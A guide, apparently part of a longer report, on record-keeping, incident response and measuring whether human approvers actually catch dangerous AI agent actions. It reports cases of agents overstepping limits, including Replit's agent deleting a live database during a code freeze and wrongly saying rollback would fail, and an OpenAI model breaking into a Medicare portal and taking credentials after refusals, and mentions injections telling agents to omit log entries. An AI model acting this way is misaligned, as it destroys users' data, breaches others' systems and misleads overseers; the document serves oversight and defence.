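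## Keeping records and responding to incidents

Some harmful actions will get through even if staff keep every safeguard switched on. The company then has to work out what the agent did, limit the damage and prevent a repeat. It can do this only if someone arranged beforehand to keep the right records.

Many organisations overestimate what they could find out about their AI systems' actions. In a survey described by Help Net Security, 84% said they could see how their AI systems use data, but only 49% said they could audit every action. At least two in five of those who claimed visibility therefore could not audit everything. They may have answered both questions honestly, because someone can know which databases an agent connects to without knowing which record it changed.

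In a survey by a security company, three in four organisations reported at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the previous year. About a quarter said an agent had accessed data it shouldn't have seen, and about a quarter said one had started an action nobody had approved. The company benefits from alarming answers, but organisations that cannot audit their agents would also fail to notice some of these events.

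### What a record must hold

To reconstruct an action, an investigator needs to know who gave the task, which agent and version carried it out, which permission allowed it, what the approver saw, exactly what the agent did, what effect it had and which content led to it. For the finance assistant's weekly email to the auditor, the record might look like this:

| Fact | Entry for job 2217 | Written by |
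|---|---|---|
| Task | Clerk 17 asked at 09:58 on 9 October: "Send this week's totals to the auditor" | Harness |
| Agent and version | Finance assistant, software version 31, with the exact model version | Harness |
| Permission | "Ask" rule for the auditor's email, version 12; token valid from 10:00 to 10:10 | Authorization server |
| Approval | Clerk 17 approved at 10:02; copy of the screen attached | Approval software |
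| Exact action | Send totals-week-41.csv, fingerprint 9f3c07, to the auditor's listed address | Mail system |
| Effect | The auditor's mail server accepted the message at 10:03 | Mail system |
| Content that led to it | The clerk's request, and a totals file made from 200 numbered invoices | Harness and accounting system |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file's contents. The code changes if the file does, so the company can later check which file went out. Every system uses the same job number, which lets an investigator match the entries.

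The record includes version numbers because models and rules change. If the assistant's mistakes began on the day of a model update, the update may have caused them. The record also includes a copy of the approval screen, partly to protect the clerk. If the screen showed only "Send report.csv", the company can hardly blame the clerk for not knowing what the file contained.

In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an executive at the networking equipment company Extreme Networks imagines an agent that repairs a network fault overnight and makes three other changes broader than anyone intended. In the morning, a person looks at the logs, assumes the agent has solved the problem and moves on. The executive recommends recording what an agent was allowed to do, and why, as well as what it did. A reviewer who saw the permission beside each change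 would be more likely to notice the extra three.

### Who should write it

A log that an agent writes about itself can contain the same mistakes as its work. If the model wrongly concludes that it attached the totals file, it will probably record that it did. A prompt injection can also include an instruction to leave something out of the log. The mail system keeps its own record of the message it handled, which the assistant has no permission to edit. In the test of multi-agent systems described earlier, the models' own records were often incomplete, while those of the surrounding software were not.

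The mail system's log has a different gap, because it does not show which invoice led the assistant to send the message. Only the harness handles everything the model reads. The company therefore needs both logs. It should copy the harness's log to a place where the agent cannot write, because a coding agent that can change files on a computer may also be able to change a log stored there.

None of this works if the agent shares an account. Suppose the finance assistant, another agent and three clerks all log in as "finance-admin", and one of them changes a supplier's bank details. The log shows only that finance-admin made the change, so the company cannot tell from it which of the five was responsible. The company also cannot cut off the assistant's access without locking out the other four.

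### Logging and staff privacy

A full record of the assistant's work also shows when the clerk started, what they asked for and how long they looked at each approval prompt. A manager could use it to rank clerks by speed, which would encourage clerks to approve requests without reading them. Staff who feel watched may also move to personal accounts that the company cannot log. The log is also worth stealing, because it gathers invoices, messages and sometimes passwords in one place.

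European law limits this kind of monitoring. In Bărbulescu v. Romania (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an employee whose employer had read his messages and dismissed him. The court told national judges to consider whether the employer gave advance notice, how far the monitoring went and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

Nobody knows beforehand which details an investigation will need, which is a reason to log everything, but the company can keep those details without letting every manager read them. It could keep the bare facts of each action for a year, and the text of requests and documents for six months in a separate store. That store could be opened only for a specific incident and with the agreement of two people. The company should also forbid the use of these records in staff appraisals and keep a list of who has read them.

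Keeping logs for only a very short time is risky because incidents can stay hidden for months. Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare health insurance, was still reviewing its logs 91 days after an OpenAI agent broke into one of its websites in 2026. If it had kept logs for only 90 days, the entries from the day of the break-in would have been deleted during the review.

### What to do after an incident

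Suppose the auditor telephones to say that this week's email contained individual invoice rows. A month ago, somebody loosened the mail rule so that the assistant could attach files it had made itself. The company could respond in this order:

1. Stop the assistant and hold its unsent mail. There is no need to wait for proof, since an afternoon without invoice matching costs little.
2. Withdraw its credentials. Replace any other password or key that it could have read while working, because a copy may now be somewhere else.
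3. Preserve the records. Suspend automatic deletion, then copy the logs, the assistant's working files and the documents it read. This has to happen before anyone restores a backup, which can overwrite the evidence.
4. Find what else the agent touched. Check every email since the rule changed, then look for other agents that read the same invoices or work under the same loose rule.
5. Undo what can be undone. Nothing will bring back the email, so the company has to ask the auditor to delete the file and confirm it in writing.
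6. Notify the people affected, in this case the suppliers. Tell them what the company knows, what it is still checking and when it will write again.
7. Change the permission that allowed the action. Restore the old mail rule, repeat the request to make sure the mail system now refuses it, and only then restart the assistant. A new sentence in the assistant's instructions would leave the same action possible.

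Notification comes sixth because a useful notice is easier to write after the search, but the company should send the first notice as soon as it knows that somebody else is affected. Similarly, the European Union's data protection law normally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator, and lets it supply the details in stages.

### Replit's deleted database

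In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database. According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

The first missing safeguard was a separate database for testing. Lemkin had assumed he had one, but at the time Replit used a single database for both testing and live data. Removing the agent's access to the live records would also have removed its access to the test data.

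Lemkin also had no working way to stop changes. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. These were only instructions to the model, and SaaStr says Replit's system could not enforce a real freeze.

The agent then made recovery harder by telling Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually anyway. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation, which said a rollback covered database changes. SaaStr accuses the agent of lying, but also says the agent had no access to this documentation, so the false answer could have been a guess. A user who believed that answer might have given up on data that still existed. A company should test its backups in advance and follow its own written recovery procedure, without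 relying on the agent that caused the damage.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit also began automatically separating test databases from live ones, which removes the access that made the deletion possible. It improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. SaaStr doubts that this mode would enforce a freeze, and still wants a record of every decision and change an agent makes.

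### The break-in at an Australian health portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was supposed to use published statistics. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports OpenAI's account that the model had difficulty finding them and gained non-public access to Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

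Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
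| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 1 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability, and the agency takes the portal offline | 4 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 4 |

(Some accounts date the break-in to 18 June, which it still was in California.)

Nothing stopped the agent while it was working, even though it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The Medicare portal also refused some of its requests. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". A monitor that raised an alarm after repeated refusals might have caught it the same day. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary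 hearing on 6 October that the company now monitors models in training in real time. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said this had allowed OpenAI to alert New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours.

OpenAI had records of the break-in for weeks before anybody looked at them. It began its review only after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion either, and Kwon agreed that it might have stayed undiscovered without OpenAI's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) adds that the review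 goes back to November 2025.

The delay in notifying Australia is the hardest part to defend. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Waiting can be reasonable, since a false alarm wastes the recipient's time and a vague one can cause panic. But after at least 29 days, OpenAI still said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials. A briefing for the responsible minister then repeated this reassurance, before OpenAI said publicly on 28 September that the model had retrieved some credentials. An agency that believes its credentials are safe has less reason to replace them, so the error could have left the portal exposed for longer. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information.

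OpenAI also sent the warning to the wrong place, an inbox for security tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia saw it. Kwon explained that staff had treated the matter as a technical problem and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. The government then lost time too. The agency rated the incident as low impact, and its chief information security officer had not contacted the AI Safety Institute by 19 September because he was concentrating on verifying and fixing the problem. One person responsible for notification, with a list of whom to call, could have contacted the institute while the technical staff worked.

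The search for other affected agencies caused further delays. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that OpenAI told the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. When the government announced the Medicare incident, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the activity at these three agencies appeared "entirely normal". Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key in Victoria and had tried and failed to bypass access controls at the institute.

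Little of this could be undone, because taking a portal offline does not retrieve what an agent has already copied. Marles called the impact relatively minor, which seems fair given that the portal held aggregate statistics. The minister responsible asked for the data to be moved from the ageing portal to the government's better-protected data site. OpenAI added network restrictions and more monitoring, and apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

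OpenAI had largely been free to choose whether to notify anyone. Fortune (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki in another incident, the company argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events. OpenAI had confirmed that incident only after Reuters reported it. A common standard would help, but OpenAI did not need one to tell a government agency that the agency's server had a security flaw.

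In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare incident. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that Albanese said they include mandatory reporting by AI companies, which he plans to legislate in 2027. The recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a reporting law. Its effect would depend on how long companies have to report and when that period begins. If they had 72 hours after their security team documented an incident, Services Australia would have heard from OpenAI by 15 August.

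## Testing whether oversight works

For 12 weeks in 2026, Services Australia could truthfully have reported no AI incidents at its Medicare portal, because its staff did not yet know that an OpenAI agent had broken in. An organisation can count only the incidents it detects, so a low count may mean good security or poor detection.

Approval rates are equally hard to interpret, because a high rate, such as the 97% Anthropic reports, can result from either safe requests or inattentive approvers. Fewer approval prompts can also mean less protection, as with the standing rules Yan tested.

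In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn that oversight without this effect becomes symbolic and creates an illusion of control. A company can rarely count the harm that oversight prevented, but it can show approvers dangerous requests and see how they respond.

### Seven measures to use together

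| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | Share of dangerous requests that people approve | Someone who refuses everything scores a perfect 0% |
| Legitimate approval rate | Share of harmless requests that people approve | Someone who approves everything scores a perfect 100% |
| Time per decision | Median seconds from prompt to answer | A slow approver may be confused or making coffee |
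| Workload | Approvers' own ratings of effort and strain | Careless approval is easy work |
| Calibration of confidence | How well people's confidence matches their accuracy | The usual score also improves when people are simply right more often |
| Time to stop | Seconds from an agent's first bad action to its last | The result depends on who is watching that day |
| Traceable share | Share of sampled actions that an investigator can trace to a task, a permission and an approver | Good records do not stop anything |

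The unsafe approval rate is a human approver's miss rate, and the legitimate approval rate is 100% minus the false-block rate. Hossain and colleagues report them as a pair because an interface can reduce unsafe approvals just by making people refuse more of everything. Suppose three approvers each see 100 requests, of which 10 are dangerous:

| Approver | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Correct decisions |
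|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 of 10 (0%) | 0 of 90 (0%) | 10% |
| Approves everything | 10 of 10 (100%) | 90 of 90 (100%) | 90% |
| Reads the requests | 2 of 10 (20%) | 85 of 90 (94%) | 93% |

The first approver, who rejects every request, has the best possible unsafe approval rate but makes the agent useless. Overall accuracy is no better a measure, because the approver who accepts every request scores within three percentage points of the one who reads them.

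Subtracting the approval rate for unsafe requests from the rate for legitimate ones gives a fairer comparison. The gap is 74 points for the approver who reads and zero for the other two, and it would average zero for someone who tossed a coin. In the ledger study, it was 37 points with the conventional prompt and 62 with the ledger. Anthropic did not publish a legitimate approval rate for its 1,053 testers. Its users accept 97% of all prompts, and if the testers accepted harmless prompts at that rate, their gap would be only about 11 points.

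Hossain and colleagues measured workload with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people rate six aspects of a task, such as mental demand and frustration. The conventional prompt averaged 27.3 and the ledger 43.0, so people approved the most unsafe requests with the interface they found easiest. A company should use workload to judge whether people can keep performing well all day, and should not treat a low score as a success in itself.

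The Brier score measures how closely people's stated confidence matches whether their decisions were right. Each decision is scored as the squared difference between the person's confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. The Brier score is the average over all decisions, and lower is better. Someone who is 90% sure of a decision scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

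The score was 0.210 with the conventional prompt and 0.143 with the ledger. Most of this improvement came from people making more correct decisions (80.8%, up from 68.3%) rather than from better calibration. Someone who claimed 68.3% confidence in every decision with the conventional prompt would have scored 0.217, and someone who claimed 80.8% in every decision with the ledger would have scored 0.155. The actual scores were only slightly better than these, so people's confidence was a weak guide to which of their decisions were wrong.

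### Checklists and tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking the oversight that the EU AI Act requires. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. The second is an empirical test that measures whether overseers notice faulty output and override it correctly while monitoring the system for a set time.

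A checklist takes few resources, but oversight can pass it without working. Tests give better evidence, but they require people who know how to run studies, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest adding a test when the checklist result is unclear. But a clear result can also be misleading. For example, a system may pass because it has a stop button, even though pressing the button leaves a background process running. It seems better to decide whether to test based on how much harm is possible.

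Regulators have begun to recommend tests of human oversight. Spain's AI supervision agency describes a "forced error" mode in its non-binding guide (AESIA (2025)). The system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the organisation analyses how people respond, before release and during training. In one example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice, mark the dose as wrong and give the correct one.

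The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, tells organisations in *Human review* to document the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance of their tests, and to log every override with its reason. It also lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option, but does not explain how to run it.

In an example from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a hiring manager weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with one click because an automated process gave a low score. An auditor who sampled only successful candidates would miss such rejections and conclude that the oversight worked.

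A European standard may eventually settle some of this. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of a draft on human oversight, has clauses on testing for automation bias, the time available to react, and overload. The draft was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, so its requirements may still change.

### Running a drill with planted requests

In a drill, a company shows its approvers harmless copies of dangerous requests during ordinary work. Airports do something similar when they project images of fictional weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags. Suppose a software company has 20 engineers who each answer 100 approval prompts a day. It could run a drill like this:

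1. Tell the engineers that drills will happen in the coming months, without giving dates, and agree with them how the company will use the results.
2. Write the requests from real incidents. One might delete a branch that other people share. Some should look dangerous at once, and others only in the light of the agent's earlier steps. For each, write a similar harmless request, such as deleting the engineer's own temporary branch, to measure legitimate approvals.
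3. Make sure nothing can run. The planted request should exist only as text on the approval screen, with no command behind either button, and a second person should check this. Use invented addresses and account numbers in case somebody tries to carry out the request by hand.
4. Place the requests at random times, with at least half after an engineer has answered 50 prompts that day. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so a drill held only in the morning would give too good a result.
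5. Keep them rare. At one dangerous plant per 1,000 prompts, the team would see two a day, or 60 in six working weeks. Real dangers are probably rarer, but at one in 10,000 the same drill would take more than a year.
6. Record each answer and how long it took. Ask about confidence after a few ordinary prompts as well, so that the question does not give the plant away.
7. If someone reports a planted request, tell them promptly that it was a drill, so that they don't spend the afternoon investigating an attack. Explain the rest to everyone when the round ends.

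AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because a deliberate error in a live system could lead to a real one. Disconnecting the request from the live system removes most of that danger, though an approver might still act on what they read. A hospital should follow AESIA's advice, but for a software team, a drill in the live system is probably worth the small remaining risk, because people who know they are in a test environment have a reason to check more carefully.

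Managers should see results for the team, not for individuals. Three planted requests are too few to judge one person reliably. If every engineer missed one in three on average, there would be a 53% chance that at least one of the 20 missed all three by bad luck. People who expect punishment for a miss may also start refusing harmless requests. If the team does badly, the company should first ask what was wrong with the prompts.

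The finance assistant's clerk approves only one email a week, so 60 trials would take more than a year even if every email contained a planted error. The company can instead check that the mail system rejects a wrong attachment and let the clerk practise on copies, but this won't establish the clerk's miss rate.

To measure the time to stop, the company can start an agent that only writes numbered lines to a test folder, have it cross an agreed limit, and count the lines it writes before the overseer stops it. To measure the traceable share of actions, someone who was not involved can pick 60 real actions at random and try to find out who asked for each one, which permission allowed it and what the approver saw.

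### How many planted requests are enough

Let m be the true miss rate and n the number of planted dangerous requests. If the trials are independent, then

chance of no misses = (1 − m)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the miss rate m at which a clean result would be only 5% likely. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound after n clean trials is about 3/n. With 60 clean trials it is 3/60, or 5%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%.

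A single miss raises the bound considerably, because the calculation then has to use the chance of one miss or none:

(1 − m)ⁿ + n × m × (1 − m)ⁿ⁻¹.

Setting this to 5% gives a bound of roughly 4.7/n. The exact figures are:

| Misses | Upper bound after 60 trials | Trials needed to support "below 5%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 59 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 93 |
| 2 | 10.1% | 124 |

The company has to choose the number of trials beforehand. If it plans 60 trials, sees one miss and then adds 33 in the hope of reaching 93 without another, it gives itself a second chance to pass. A team with a true miss rate of 5% would pass the original test 4.6% of the time, but 7.3% of the time with the extension.

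Good teams can also fail this test. Approvers who miss only 2% of dangerous requests have about a 30% chance of getting through 60 trials without a miss. One miss therefore does not prove that the oversight is bad, but it does mean the company cannot yet claim a miss rate below 5%. Very poor oversight is much easier to detect. Approvers who missed dangerous requests at the same rate as Anthropic's testers would miss, on average, between eight and nine of the first ten.

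The calculation also assumes that the trials represent the whole team. Suppose 2 of the 20 engineers approve everything and the other 18 never miss, so the team's miss rate is 10%. If the company gives 12 planted requests to each of five randomly chosen engineers, there is a 55% chance that it tests neither careless engineer. It would then see no misses in 60 trials and wrongly claim that the team's miss rate is below 5%. If it instead gave three requests to each of the 20 engineers, it would see six misses in 60 trials.

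Results for one part of the day need a sample of requests from that period. If 30 of the 60 requests came late in the day and nobody missed any of them, the upper bound on the late-day miss rate would be about 10%.

### Whether the results apply to ordinary work

A company that relies on published studies instead of its own drills has to judge how much each study's conditions differ from those of its own work. The short sessions and frequent malicious requests in the ledger study probably made people more alert than they would be in ordinary work, so unsafe approval rates may be higher in practice. But the volunteers were unpaid and had nothing of their own at stake, which could have made them less careful.

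Anthropic's study was more realistic in that dangerous commands were rarer. Working on an unfamiliar project probably lowered the testers' catch rate, but knowing they were being evaluated may have raised it, so nobody can simply adjust the 13.6% to get a figure for a particular office.

The ledger study's 960 decisions come from only 80 people, 20 for each interface, so one person who approves everything can shift an interface's unsafe approval rate by up to five percentage points. Hossain and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that allows for lenient individuals and difficult scenarios, which is one reason their intervals are so wide. They did not register their analysis in advance, and they describe it as exploratory.

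Repeated testing also changes behaviour, because a person who discovers one planted request will look for the next. Later trials may therefore measure how people act when they expect a test. If the catch rate rises sharply after each person's first planted request, responses to that first request are the better guide to ordinary work.

Companies that sell agents have produced much of the field evidence, and they choose what to measure and publish. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review "on every measure we tested", but its experiment with testers did not measure wrongly blocked commands. A buyer can ask the vendor for that figure and ask who chose the dangerous commands. The buyer would get more convincing evidence by repeating the test with its own staff.

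A company's own drill can be biased too. A security team that designed the approval prompt may write planted requests that the prompt happens to display well, so an internal auditor or an outside tester should write some of them. The drill should also test safeguards together. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that each would leave responsibility to the other, which testing each overseer separately would not reveal.

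### When to test again

Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled how often to repeat these tests, or whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger one. AESIA asks for special attention whenever a new version of the data or model arrives. For agents, at least four changes justify a new drill:

- A new model makes different mistakes, so the old planted requests may no longer resemble them. If it makes fewer mistakes, approvers will have less reason to refuse anything and may stop looking.
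- New tools produce requests that approvers have not seen before. An engineer who is good at judging shell commands may not know what a suspicious payment looks like.
- Wider permissions make each miss more expensive. Raising a payment cap from $5,000 to $10,000 doubles the largest loss from one wrong approval, so the company may need a lower miss rate than before.
- More agents per overseer means less attention for each. An overseer who looks at each agent in turn for one minute leaves each of three agents alone for two minutes at a time, and each of twelve for eleven. At two deletions a second, the longest unwatched stretch would cost 240 messages in the first case and 1,320 in the second.

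Results from the previous model should not count towards the test of its replacement. If the previous model had sixty clean trials and the replacement has had five, the evidence supports only a failure rate "below 45%" for the replacement. Attention can fade even when nothing changes, so a smaller drill every few months is also sensible.

The company should run the new drill with a small group before rolling out the change to everyone, and decide in advance what result would stop the rollout. If the approvers do badly, reminding them to be careful is unlikely to help much. The company can keep the old limits, have software block the requests people missed, or cut the number of prompts and test again.
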